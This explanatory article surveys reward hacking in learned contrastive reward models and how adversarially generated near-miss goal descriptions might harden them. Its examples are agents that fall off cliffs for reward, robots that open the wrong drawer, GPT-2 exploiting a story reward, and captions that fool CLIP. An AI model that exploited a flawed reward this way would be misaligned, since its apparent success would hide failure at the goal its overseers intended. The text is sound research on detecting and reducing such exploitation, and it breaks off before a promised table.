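# Hardening learned reward models by adversarially generating contrasting goal descriptions

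## Reward models that match behaviour to a goal description

In reinforcement learning, a program called the policy acts, receives a number called the reward for what it did, and learns to repeat behaviour that earned a high reward. In a video game, the reward can be the score. Nobody knows how to write a formula for "tidy the room", so engineers often train a second program, called a reward model, to score the policy's behaviour. The policy then learns from these scores.

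Suppose a phone app pays a child pocket money for a tidy bedroom, based on one photograph taken from the doorway. The app was trained on thousands of photographs of tidy and messy rooms, and it judges those correctly nearly every time. The child soon discovers that clothes under the bed earn as much as clothes in the drawers. The app is the reward model, the child is the policy, and putting clothes under the bed is exploitation, also known as reward hacking, in which training raises the learned reward without bringing the true goal any closer. The app was accurate on its training photographs but still failed here, because hardly any of them showed a room that someone had arranged to get paid by the app.

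Some reward models take their goal as a sentence. A contrastive reward model learns to score matching pairs of behaviour and description above mismatched pairs, so specifying a new task takes only one line of text. Such models can confuse sentences that share most of their words. One proposed defence is to train the model on contrasting descriptions, which are close to the true description but false of the behaviour. In this approach, a generator searches for contrasting descriptions that the model gets wrong.

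### From a sentence to a reward

The usual design has two neural networks, called encoders. One turns an image into a long list of numbers, and the other turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Each list is called an embedding and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Training turns the arrows of an image and its caption towards each other and pushes the arrows of unrelated pairs apart. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes CLIP, the best-known model of this kind, which was trained on 400 million image–text pairs to predict which caption goes with which image.

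How well an image fits a sentence then comes down to the angle between two arrows. The standard measure is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, and ‖u‖ is the length of the arrow u. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions (Le-Khac, Healy and Smeaton, 2020, *Contrastive Representation Learning*). Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the cosine directly as the reward. At each step they rendered the scene, encoded the image, compared it with the encoding of a goal such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and passed the cosine to a standard learning algorithm.

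A reward model sometimes needs more than a single image to judge whether behaviour matches a description. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) trains instruction-following agents in BabyAI, a simulated grid of coloured objects. One BabyAI instruction is "put the green ball next to the red key". Reversing it to "put the red key next to the green ball" changes which object the agent should move, but the last frame of either episode shows a ball beside a key and not which of them moved. A reward model that receives only that frame cannot learn to tell the two apart, however much it trains on descriptions. Żołna and colleagues make the same point about "pick up a box in front of you", where "in front" refers to where the agent stood at the start. Their reward model therefore processes the whole episode and gives a reward only at the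 end.

### Two losses

A loss is the quantity that training pushes down. For one episode, let s₁ be its similarity to the true description and s₂ to s_N its similarities to N − 1 negatives, which are pairs that training labels as mismatches. The InfoNCE loss, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced, is

L = −log [ exp(s₁/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + … + exp(s_N/τ)) ]

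The fraction is the probability of picking the true description out of the line-up. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity count. Suppose the agent has carried the green ball over to the red key, and τ is 0.1:

| Description | Similarity s | exp(s/τ) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| put the green ball next to the red key (true) | 0.34 | 29.96 | 41% |
| put the red key next to the green ball | 0.37 | 40.45 | 55% |
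| go to the yellow key | 0.10 | 2.72 | 4% |

The loss is −log 0.41, or 0.89. Replacing the reversal with a second irrelevant instruction that also has similarity 0.10 raises the true description's share to 85% and lowers the loss to 0.17, although the encoders and the episode are the same. A model trained only against irrelevant alternatives has little left to learn from this episode, even while it ranks the reversal above the true description.

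The logistic loss treats every pair separately, as a match or a mismatch. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a learned scale t and a learned offset b, it is

- for a matching pair: −log σ(t·s + b)
- for a mismatched pair: −log(1 − σ(t·s + b))

Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues trained image–text models this way in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), and Żołna and colleagues used a loss of the same form on true and swapped instructions. With t = 10 and b = −3, the three pairs in the table contribute 0.51, 1.10 and 0.13 to the loss, so the reversal again adds the most.

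InfoNCE over descriptions depends only on the gaps between one episode's scores, so adding 0.2 to all three similarities in the table leaves the loss at 0.89. A policy's goal sentence stays fixed while its behaviour varies, so behaviour that raises the score of every sentence at once earns reward without increasing that loss. CLIP-style training reduces this problem by applying the softmax twice, once across the texts and once across the images, as Zhai and colleagues write out. The logistic loss penalises a high-scoring mismatch regardless of the other scores.

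### The proposal as a loop

1. Take an episode and a description that is true of it. The agent carries the green ball to the red key.
2. Generate contrasting descriptions: the reversal, say, or "put the green ball next to the red box".
3. Score each one against the episode and keep those that come out almost as high as the true description, or higher. These are candidate hard negatives.
4. Check that each survivor really is false of the episode, and discard any that is not.
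5. Retrain the reward model with the remaining descriptions as negatives.
6. Run the generator against the retrained model and repeat.

Step 3 makes step 4 harder. "Place the green ball beside the red key" is a paraphrase, so a decent reward model will score it high and it will pass the filter. If it then enters training labelled as a mismatch, it is a false negative, because the description is true. As the reward model improves, a larger share of the high-scoring descriptions will be correct.

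The benchmark in *Can LLMs Deceive CLIP?* (Ahn, Yun and colleagues, 2025) is the closest working version of steps 2 to 4. A language model edits a true caption, and the edit counts as a success only if CLIP scores it above the original. The similarities in the worked example come from this paper. CLIP gave 0.37 to a caption with "accidentally typing an email" and 0.34 to the true caption, which had "reaching for the keys" instead. In another case, CLIP scored "a bed is sitting on a baby" above the correct description of the photograph.

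The validity check used several models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. All of them had to agree that neither the original nor the edit followed from the other closely enough to count as a paraphrase. On 1,000 samples, their verdicts matched GPT-4's more than 93% of the time. However, the check only compares text, so it can miss false negatives. A caption that mentions a baby's blue hat differs in meaning from one that doesn't, but it is still accurate if the baby is wearing one. In a simulator, software can compare the description with the recorded positions of the objects, which is a much more reliable test.

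Ahn and colleagues also ran into generator collapse, in which a generator keeps producing the same few outputs. When the method did not encourage variety, edits relied on a few words such as "man", "woman" and "vintage". They measured the diversity of edits by entropy and used it to select training samples for the generator. Their method trains the generator to find more errors, while the loop above would also have to train the model that makes those errors.

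### Where negatives come from

Most existing work gets its wrong descriptions by cheaper means than a full adversarial search.

| Kind of negative | Source of the wrong description | Example for the green-ball episode |
|---|---|---|
| Random | any other description in the data | go to the yellow key |
| Mined | a similar description from the data | put the green ball next to the blue key |
| Rule-made | a fixed edit, such as swapping two nouns | put the red key next to the green ball |
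| LLM-written | a language model asked for a plausible falsehood | leave the green ball one square short of the red key |
| Adversarially learned | a generator trained on the current model's errors | whatever now scores too high |

Random negatives take no extra work to produce, but many are too easy to recognise as mismatches. Żołna and colleagues note that if a swapped instruction names an object missing from the room, the mismatch is plain from the first frame, before the agent has acted. Random negatives can also be true descriptions. Zhai and colleagues call the assumption that other captions in a batch do not fit the image "noisy and imperfect".

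In *CounterAlign*, Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026) train a reward for robot policies on instructions mined from their own dataset, choosing those whose similarity to the original lies between a lower and an upper threshold. When they replace both the instruction and the action, the new pair may match by chance, so they treat it as unlabelled rather than as a mismatch. Mining can only return sentences that somebody has already written. Rules can make new ones, but Ahn and colleagues object that swapping words often produces nonsense, which a model can learn to spot without looking at the image. Language models can write many new, fluent sentences.

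*Understanding Hard Negatives in Noise Contrastive Estimation* (2021) formulates adversarial negative sampling as a game in which the model minimises the loss while an adversary chooses the distribution of negatives that maximises it. For a fixed model and a finite list of candidates, the adversary does best by choosing the highest-scoring wrong answers. A learned generator is therefore worth using only when the list is too long to score, as it is for free-form sentences. *Adversarial Contrastive Estimation* (2018) mixes negatives from such a generator with random ones, so that training can still use the random negatives when the generator finds no hard ones. The review *Negative Sampling for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2022) reports that false negatives remain a problem for adversarial sampling too.

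### Changing the description or changing the behaviour

Another way to build a mismatch is to keep the goal description and change the episode. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018) takes its negative examples from the agent's own experience, pairing each instruction with states the agent reached while following it. In RLHF, which trains language models on a reward model fitted to human preferences, *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trains an adversary to write bad responses that the reward model overrates. Some projects change both the description and the episode, such as *RoboReward* (2026), which relabels robot videos with other instructions and cuts successful videos short.

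Negative examples taken from the agent's own episodes train the reward model on behaviour the policy actually produces. But as the agent improves, more of these episodes are successes, and training still labels them as failures. Replacing an episode's instruction with a randomly drawn one mostly avoids this problem, since an episode that satisfies one instruction rarely satisfies another. However, Żołna and colleagues point out that the reward model then no longer trains on the agent's episodes paired with their original instructions. Its scores for those pairs may be inaccurate, and the agent could exploit them.

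Probably the most serious doubt about the proposal is whether what a model learns from sentences carries over to new behaviour, which only experiments can settle. A model may learn to distinguish the green-ball sentence from its reversal on every recorded episode and still give too much reward to an odd manoeuvre that no recording contains.

### Offline accuracy and resistance to exploitation

Those experiments need to test whether a policy trained on the hardened reward model exploits it less than a policy trained with the same effort on the unhardened one exploits that model. This requires training both policies and measuring success with something other than the reward model. Many papers instead report better accuracy on a fixed test set, which takes less work but is weaker evidence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the general reason: the reward model learns from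 one distribution of outputs, optimisation moves the policy to a different one, and good predictions on the first don't guarantee good predictions on the second.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found the gap in a robot task. The robot was told to open the middle drawer, and its reward came from Robometer, a learned model that scores camera images against an instruction. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer separated successes from failures well, with an AUROC (the chance that a random success outscores a random failure) of .850. After training with this reward, task success had risen by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that failed because the robot opened a different drawer had risen by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own completion signal raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6 points, the latter within the margin of error.

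The overall accuracy figure was high because most failures were feeble attempts that opened nothing, and those are easy to mark down. Between successes and wrong-drawer failures the AUROC was .539, close to a coin toss. Luo and colleagues explain the outcome with a formula for training that penalises drift from the starting policy, where β is the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, the frequency p(c) of an outcome c changes as

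∂ log p(c) / ∂(1/β) = (mean reward of c) − (mean reward of all attempts)

Successes averaged a reward of .64, wrong-drawer failures .61, and all attempts together .32. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both scored far above the overall average, so training makes both more common, even though the reward model scored successes slightly higher.

Results on a fixed test set can also make a reward model for language models look better or worse than it is. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that reward models with high accuracy on a stock dataset but low accuracy on the policy's own outputs trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), a strongly adversarially trained reward model had a worse held-out loss than the ordinary one, yet a language-model judge preferred the policies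 trained on it.

Luo and colleagues recommend adding hard negatives in which the robot performs the same action on another object. Their own fix instead leaves Robometer's weights unchanged and re-renders each scene with the unnamed objects back in their starting places. No published study appears to have run the whole process, from generating contrasting descriptions to training a policy against the hardened model, so the evidence has to come from tests of its parts.

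## What happened when agents were trained on unhardened contrastive rewards

Hardening a reward model is worthwhile only if ordinary contrastive rewards fail in the way hardening is meant to fix. In early experiments, some agents learned exactly the behavior described in their goal, while others earned reward for falling off cliffs.

### Agents that learned from CLIP

Rocamonde and colleagues tried to teach a simulated humanoid robot eight poses, describing each in one sentence and using CLIP's cosine similarity as the only reward. The robot learned to kneel, sit in the lotus position, stand up, raise its arms and do the splits with a 100% success rate. It succeeded at "hands on hips" in 64% of episodes, and never succeeded at crossing its arms or standing on one leg. One author judged 100 episodes per pose, counting an episode as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of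 it.

Standing on one leg may be impossible in that simulator because the robot's feet are round. The trouble with the arms is more relevant here, because Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP cannot distinguish similar-looking poses, such as standing with crossed arms and just standing.

They also trained the kneeling task with four CLIP models of different sizes. The largest produced a 100% success rate and the other three produced 0%. An offline measure of how well CLIP's scores matched human labels of kneeling and non-kneeling images improved smoothly with size, so it did not indicate the size at which training would start to succeed. The largest model's success also depended on the simulator's appearance. With the original colours and camera, it reached only 36%. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%.

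The same paper introduced goal-baseline regularisation, which adds a second sentence describing the scene in its default state. For every pose the baseline was "a humanoid robot". Let g, b and s be the embeddings of the goal, the baseline and the image, each scaled to length 1, and let L be the line through b and g. The reward is

R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj_L(s) + (1 − α) · s − g‖²

where proj_L(s) is the point on L closest to s, and α sets the strength of the regularisation. At α = 0 the formula reduces to the plain cosine, s · g. At α = 1 the image affects the reward only through s · g − s · b, which measures how much better it fits the goal than the baseline.

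Suppose g · b is 0.8. The first frame has similarity 0.30 to the goal and 0.26 to the baseline, and the second has 0.31 and 0.30. Plain cosine similarity to the goal ranks the second frame higher. With α = 1, the first frame gets the higher reward, 0.968 compared with 0.955, because much of the second frame's similarity to the goal came from just showing a robot.

The baseline sentence therefore partly serves as a contrasting description, but only at scoring time, since the encoders never train on it. It is also an easy alternative, because "a humanoid robot" is true of every frame. A near miss for crossed arms would be "a humanoid robot standing up".

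Regularisation brought CLIP's scores for kneeling closer to the human labels, especially with the smaller models. However, all of the eight-pose results above used α = 0. When Rocamonde and colleagues added the baseline for the three poses that had gone badly, the agents still did badly, and larger values of α made the results worse.

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, scored the goal against more alternatives. They trained agents to find, lift and move objects in a simulated house, and to open apps on an emulated Android phone. At each step, a frozen CLIP model compared the image with the goal sentence and with other goals from the same set of tasks, then computed the goal's probability among them, as in the InfoNCE loss. If that probability exceeded a threshold, the agent received a reward of 1 and the episode ended. Otherwise it received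 no reward. For an agent told to open Gmail, the possible alternatives include opening Chrome or Calculator, which it is also likely to do by mistake. Baumli and colleagues did not have a language model write the alternatives, but left that for future work.

In experiments by Baumli and colleagues, the learned and true rewards rose together, with a persistent gap between them. Rewards from larger CLIP models had smaller errors on a fixed dataset and produced better agents. The team saw no reward hacking within their training budget, but they defined it narrowly as the true reward dropping while the learned one kept rising. In the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, success and wrong-drawer failures both rose, so a check for falling success would have missed the problem.

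### Agents that did worse with the reward than without it

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave their agents longer tasks. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent followed a walkthrough of 97 instructions. In Minigrid it had to touch several objects in the right order, and in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, the instructions led towards mining a diamond. The agent received the game's own rare rewards and another based on the cosine similarity between its behaviour and the current instruction.

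On all three games, agents with this extra reward scored lower than agents without it. In Minigrid, the score fell from 24.9 to 12.4 with a reward computed from single frames, and to 19.4 with one computed from changes over several frames. Maps of Montezuma's Revenge showed that agents earned reward in large areas far from any goal, including the drops where they fell to their deaths.

Huang and colleagues blame two weaknesses of cosine similarity. Sentences that share most of their words get similar embeddings even when they describe different outcomes, as with "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill". The embeddings also carry little information about order or completeness, so an agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may earn a high score for only picking up the tool. In tests of these weaknesses, scores stayed high when the researchers played episodes backwards, negated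 instructions, swapped the order of two-part tasks or cut off one of the parts.

The reward models in this study had already had some training on contrasting descriptions, which should reduce these errors. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on expert episodes from each game and included similarly altered pairs as hard negatives. On held-out Crafter data, about 98% of the pairs that the model accepted were true matches, but the agents still did badly.

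This reward was already partly hardened, so the result suggests that a fixed recipe of hard negatives is not enough. The likely reason is that the altered pairs came from expert play, while a learning agent spends most of its time in situations that experts never reach. The experiments don't show how much the hard negatives helped, because no agents were trained on the same reward model without them.

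### False rewards and missed rewards

A reward model can reward behaviour that doesn't fulfil the instruction, or fail to reward behaviour that does. Huang and colleagues argue, on both theoretical and experimental grounds, that the first error does more damage.

The theory treats the language reward as an estimate h(s) of how much future reward the agent can get from state s. The estimate is pessimistic if, for every state,

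max over actions of [r(s, a) + γ · E h(s′)] ≥ h(s)

where r is the game's own reward, s′ is the next state and γ discounts later rewards. In words, looking one step ahead never reveals that the estimate promised too much. Earlier work on such estimates showed that pessimism limits how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. A missed reward leaves that limit in place. A single overestimate can break it, and the agent may then seek out more overestimated states. But losing a guarantee doesn't prove that the agent will do worse, so the experiments have to carry the argument.

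In one experiment, Huang and colleagues replaced CLIP with rewards computed from the agent's true position in Montezuma's Revenge. They also gave agents an exploration bonus, which rewards reaching unfamiliar situations. With the bonus alone, agents always reached the goal. When the researchers added small rewards for coming near the right places, the success rate fell to 73.3%. When they rewarded agents for later instructions before the earlier ones were complete, the rate fell to 16.7%. Agents kept walking towards the final door without the key.

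Huang and colleagues treat the bonus-only agent as one that missed all its language rewards, and conclude that missed rewards do less harm. This conclusion holds only when something else makes the agent explore. With neither the bonus nor an instruction reward, the same learning algorithm never reached the goal, but adding a perfect instruction reward raised its success rate to 100%.

Their remedy, BIMI (binary mutual information), makes the reward stingier:

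R = max(𝟙[p(l | τ) ≥ q] − p(l), 0)

Here τ is the agent's recent behaviour, not a temperature, and p(l | τ) is its similarity to instruction l. The first term is 1 if the similarity reaches the threshold q, which Huang and colleagues set so that about 90% of true pairs would pass. The agent can receive this reward only once. The second term, p(l), is the share of time steps in the previous round of training at which the model classified the instruction as fulfilled. An instruction that seems fulfilled 30% of the time therefore gives a reward of 0.7, and one that always seems fulfilled gives none.

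| Added to the game's own reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| single-frame language reward | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| the same with BIMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| the same with BIMI and exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

BIMI tripled the Minigrid score, but combining it with the exploration bonus barely beat the bonus alone. In Montezuma's Revenge, the combination did far better than the bonus alone. In Crafter, every agent with a language reward scored below the agent without one. Huang and colleagues point out that a Crafter player must keep drinking to survive, while BIMI discounts anything that happens often. They also found that fixed instructions poorly suited a game where a zombie may attack at any moment.

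BIMI changes the reward the agent gets for a given similarity score, but not the score itself. If the blue pill scores as high as the red one, it will still pass the threshold.

### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement between Baumli and Huang comes from how they rewarded the agent. Baumli and colleagues compared the goal with alternatives and gave a single reward if the result exceeded a threshold. Huang and colleagues started from rewards that accumulated continuously up to a cap for each instruction, with the agent then moving on to the next instruction. An agent could collect the full amount by staying somewhere that looked about right. Switching to a single thresholded reward, without BIMI's second term, raised the single-frame score in Minigrid from 12.4 to 31.2. In Montezuma's Revenge the switch made no real difference (0.142 against 0.137), so the reward rule can't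 be the whole explanation.

The tasks differed too, because a screenshot is enough to tell whether Gmail is open but not whether an agent touched three objects in the right order. Minigrid's coloured shapes also look nothing like the photographs CLIP was trained on, and even after fine-tuning, only about 70% of the pairs the models accepted were true matches.

Short training can make a reward look worse or better than it is. Huang and colleagues trained agents for 1 million frames, or 8 million for Montezuma's Revenge, a game that takes roughly a billion to master. In runs this short, a reward that slows learning lowers the agent's score, even if the agent would eventually have recovered. A limited budget also weakens the favourable result from Baumli and colleagues, because exploitation may appear only after long training.

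They also asked different questions. Baumli and colleagues checked whether agents improved at all, and Huang and colleagues checked whether they improved more than agents without a language reward. Agents trained on the same reward could improve, but no more than agents trained without it.

### Stories scored against critiques

Contrastive rewards have also caused problems with text. *Cut the CARP* (Matiana, Smith et al., 2021) introduced CARP, a model trained at the research group EleutherAI on 1.3 million story-critique pairs. CARP works like CLIP, with stories in place of images, and its scores correlated strongly with human judgements.

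In *Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues (2022) then used CARP as the reward to train GPT-2, a small language model, to write stories that fitted a given description. CARP's negatives were simply critiques of other stories. For some descriptions GPT-2 exploited the reward and its writing broke down, and for others it learned nothing. Castricato and colleagues attribute this to CARP's many middling scores, which gave the learning algorithm little signal to learn from.

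To strengthen the signal, they grouped the critiques by their embeddings, labelled the groups by hand and picked six topics that lay far apart: family, music, accidents, religion, imagery and fighting. They then tuned CARP on 1,000 examples per topic to choose among them. This included prompt tuning, which learns a prompt's embeddings instead of relying on human-written words.

In a test, 25 readers identified the intended topic in 61.5% of passages from the model trained on the tuned reward, compared with 53.3% with the original CARP. GPT-NeoX-20B, which is more than twenty times larger and had the topic in its prompt, reached 48.9%. A similar reward for good, neutral and evil characters raised accuracy from 50.6% to 67.5%.

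This improvement came from moving the alternatives further apart, which is the opposite of adding contrasting descriptions. It helps a user who is content with six topics, but not one who wants to specify a fine distinction. The readers also judged only what a passage was about, not how well it was written. One of the tuned model's "imagery" passages describes a creature "putrefying everything around it to a damnable criseness".

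### How often newer rewards get exploited

Many newer systems replace the cosine with a vision-language model that takes the goal and the images and outputs a score. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on 40 robot tasks. Each robot started with random movements and learned only from the model's scores. Robots reached a 50% success rate on 7 tasks with GPT-5 as the reward model and on 5 tasks with Gemini.

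Schroeder and colleagues compared each model's progress estimates with the true reward. Robots trained on rewards from GPT-5 or Gemini failed mainly because they found behaviour that the models overrated. One recurring error was rewarding a robot for holding its gripper close to an object, or lined up with it, when the task was unfinished. SOLE-R1, which they trained specifically to estimate progress, reached 50% success on 24 tasks. Its failures usually came from a reward too flat or noisy to learn from. Its training data included many clumsy and failed attempts, and a version trained only on expert attempts led to substantially more exploitation. This supports training reward models on bad behaviour, but doesn't show whether false descriptions would help in the same way.

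Other 2026 papers report similar errors without measuring how common they are. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, the reward for assembling a nut rose throughout training although the robot never completed the task. Guo, Lee and colleagues found in *VLAW* that an off-the-shelf model was too inaccurate to label robot attempts. They fine-tuned it on real successes and failures and accepted a "yes" only above a set probability, which removed many false positives. *RoboReward* documents that even a model built for robotics gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel it was meant to put it on.

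The measurements closest to a contrastive reward come from Luo and colleagues, who tested the reward models LIV and Robometer. LIV scores the similarity between the final image and the instruction. In one set of experiments, training could only choose among preset random inputs to the robot's policy, not change the policy itself. Even so, wrong-object failures increased in 11 of 20 runs, including some with each reward model.

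With full training, the outcome depended heavily on the scene. A robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block while a similar cube was nearby. In one arrangement, the robot stacked the wrong cube in 69% of attempts after training on Robometer, up from 20% before, while in two others the training eliminated this error. On a physical robot, policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% before that training and 10.0% after training on true task completion. These tasks all included a tempting wrong object, so the figures show how bad exploitation can get, not how common it is.

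Luo and colleagues also tried a much more specific baseline sentence, subtracting the score for an instruction that named the wrong drawer from the score for the correct instruction. The resulting reward ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes. When they changed the instruction to ask for the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. It had learned to recognise drawer-opening but not to use the word specifying which drawer, so comparing two instructions at scoring time could not supply that distinction.

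## What the loss functions predict about harder negatives

A reward model has to learn to recognise near misses during training, and the formulas for the two losses predict much about what harder negatives can contribute. The model learns far more from near misses than from irrelevant descriptions, but as the search moves to harder negatives, more of the descriptions it finds are true. InfoNCE over descriptions also leaves one exploitable error that no number of contrasting descriptions can remove.

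### How much each negative teaches

Training adjusts the encoders in small steps, and the gradient of the loss determines the size and direction of each step. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, derived the gradient of InfoNCE. If P_j is the softmax share of description j, then

- for each negative j: ∂L/∂s_j = P_j / τ
- for the true description: ∂L/∂s₁ = −(total share of the negatives) / τ

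Training raises the score of the true description and lowers the scores of the negatives. The gradient on the true description's score is equal in magnitude to the sum of the gradients on the negatives' scores.

In the green-ball example, where τ was 0.1, the reversal had 55% of the softmax probability and "go to the yellow key" had 4%. Their gradients are 5.5 and 0.37, so the reversal's is about 15 times larger. The gradient on the true description is 5.9 in the opposite direction, and it drops to 1.5 if a second irrelevant instruction replaces the reversal.

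As the model improves, near misses contribute more to the gradient relative to unrelated descriptions. Suppose the true description has reached a similarity of 0.9, a near miss is at 0.8 and unrelated descriptions are at 0.2. With a temperature of 0.1, one near miss then contributes as much as exp(0.6/0.1) ≈ 403 unrelated descriptions. A large batch can supply that many, but the model wouldn't learn from them what separates the true description from the near miss.

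*Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) gives the gradient for the embedding of the episode itself. The episode's arrow moves in the direction

(arrow of the true description) − (weighted average of the negatives' arrows)

and the step is larger when the negatives have a larger total share. With irrelevant negatives, this difference mostly reflects the episode's subject matter, such as balls and keys. With the reversal as the main negative, it reflects whatever separates the two sentences. If the text encoder gives both sentences almost the same arrow, the difference is close to zero and the episode's arrow hardly moves, however large the reversal's share. The text encoder then has to separate the sentences first.

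Lowering the temperature also increases the relative weight of hard negatives. The loss pushes down the reversal's score 1.3 times as hard as the yellow-key instruction's at τ = 1, 15 times as hard at τ = 0.1, and 221 times as hard at τ = 0.05. Wang and Liu trained image models at both extremes. With τ approaching zero, where only the highest-scoring negative counts, the model learned nothing useful. With τ approaching infinity, where all negatives count equally, it did much worse than with ordinary InfoNCE, but became competitive once they added a rule that picked out hard negatives. Lowering the temperature and deliberately selecting hard negatives therefore have partly the same effect.

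Under the logistic loss, the gradient for a negative is t · σ(t·s + b), which depends only on that negative's own score. With the earlier values of t = 10 and b = −3, the gradient is 6.7 for the reversal and 1.2 for the yellow-key instruction, so the reversal's gradient is still more than five times as large.

In *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020) found that harder negatives can speed up training. On the image dataset STL10, their method needed 60 passes through the data to match what SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, achieved in 400. They suspect larger gradients are part of the reason.

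### Harder samples contain more true descriptions

These gradients don't depend on whether a negative is false. They push away a paraphrase with a similarity of 0.9 more strongly than a near miss at 0.8, even though the paraphrase is correct.

Robinson and colleagues choose negatives with a rule that has an adjustable hardness β:

probability of choosing d ∝ exp(β · similarity of d) · p(d)

Here p(d) is how often d occurs in the data. At β = 0 the rule samples at random, and larger values of β favour descriptions that the current model scores highly.

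In an invented example, an episode is compared with 1,000 equally common descriptions. Ten are true and have a similarity of 0.9, 90 are near misses at 0.8, and 900 are unrelated at 0.2. At β = 10, the true descriptions have a total weight of 10 · e⁹, or about 81,000. The near misses have 90 · e⁸, or about 268,000, and the unrelated descriptions have 900 · e², or about 6,700. False negatives, which are the true descriptions used as negatives, therefore make up 23% of the total weight.

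| β | True (false negatives) | Near misses | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 5 | 11% | 59% | 30% |
| 10 | 23% | 75% | 2% |
| 30 | 69% | 31% | 0% |

Some hardness clearly helps here, since the share of near misses rises from 9% to 75%. That share peaks at 76% when β is about 9. Beyond that, extra hardness mostly replaces near misses with true descriptions.

A fixed β also becomes riskier as the reward model improves. If training pushes the near misses down from 0.8 to 0.6, the share of false negatives at β = 10 rises from 23% to 65%.

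At τ = 0.1, InfoNCE then weights each negative by exp(10 · similarity), which has the same effect as raising β by another 10. At β = 10, the false negatives are 23% of the sample but receive about 45% of the total weight.

The experiments by Robinson and colleagues are consistent with this. In ordinary training, a larger β did not necessarily produce better image embeddings. When they used class labels to supply examples that were truly from the same class, which improved their correction for false negatives, accuracy rose with β until it levelled off.

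At moderate settings, hard sampling with the correction raised accuracy on tinyImageNet from 53.4% to 57.0%. On CIFAR10, the gain was small and disappeared with more negatives. These tests measured how well the embeddings supported image classification, so they are evidence about representations, not about whether a policy would exploit a reward model.

### Subtracting the expected false negatives

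The correction comes from Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*. It reduces the effect of false negatives without identifying them. If a share ρ of the candidates is true, then the average of exp(s/τ) over all candidates mixes an average over the true ones with an average over the false ones. Rearranging gives

average over false = (average over all − ρ · average over true) / (1 − ρ)

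The debiased loss uses this estimate for the negatives. A floor keeps the estimate from falling below the lowest value it could really have.

In the invented example, with random sampling and τ = 0.1, the average is 356 over all descriptions and 8,103 over the true ones. Setting ρ to the correct 1% gives (356 − 0.01 × 8,103) / 0.99 = 278, which is exactly the average over the 990 false descriptions. The correction needs other true descriptions of the same episode and the right value of ρ, which the theory assumes is the same for every episode.

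A wrong guess for ρ can badly distort the estimate. A guess of 2% gives 198, which is 29% too low. A guess of 5% makes the estimate negative, so the floor replaces it. Because the floor is a constant, the negatives, including near misses, then have no effect on training for that episode.

Real data rarely have a single ρ. In *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained models on chest X-rays and their reports, where "Heart is enlarged" and "Cardiomegaly" describe the same condition. Common findings each appear in 10–25% of reports, while many others are rare. They estimated a separate ρ for each text from its probability under a language model, assuming that more probable texts describe more common conditions. This worked better than using one ρ for all texts.

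Goal descriptions vary in the same way, because "move something" is true of far more episodes than "put the green ball next to the red key". The assumption may not need to hold exactly, though, since Chuang and colleagues found that a constant ρ still helped on datasets with uneven classes.

*I-Con* (2025) suggests leaving the softmax unchanged and putting the uncertainty into the labels. The recorded description would get a target below 100%, and each of the other descriptions would get a small probability of being right instead of 0%.

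Robinson and colleagues' correction is exact only at β = 0, because it subtracts the original ρ even when sampling favours high-scoring candidates. In the invented example, ρ is 1%, but true descriptions make up 23% of the hard sample at β = 10. Subtracting 1% gives an estimate of 4,051, while the average over the false descriptions in that sample is 2,909. With hard sampling, the correction still improved results on images but caused numerical problems on sentences.

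A trained generator has no stable ρ, since its share of true descriptions can change with every update to the generator or the reward model. The loop described earlier therefore needs a validity check on individual descriptions.

### What the generator gains from true descriptions

The proposal sets up a game in which the reward model lowers the loss and the generator raises it. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, analysed a game of this kind between a generator of fake data and a discriminator that separates fake from real. The same result applies to the logistic loss. For one episode, let p(d) be how often people describe it as d, and g(d) how often the generator produces d as a negative. With equal numbers of matches and negatives, the best possible scorer gives d the probability

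D(d) = p(d) / (p(d) + g(d))

Suppose people describe the green-ball episode as "put the green ball next to the red key" 60% of the time and "place the green ball beside the red key" 40% of the time. The table gives the lowest loss any scorer can reach, counting one match and one negative.

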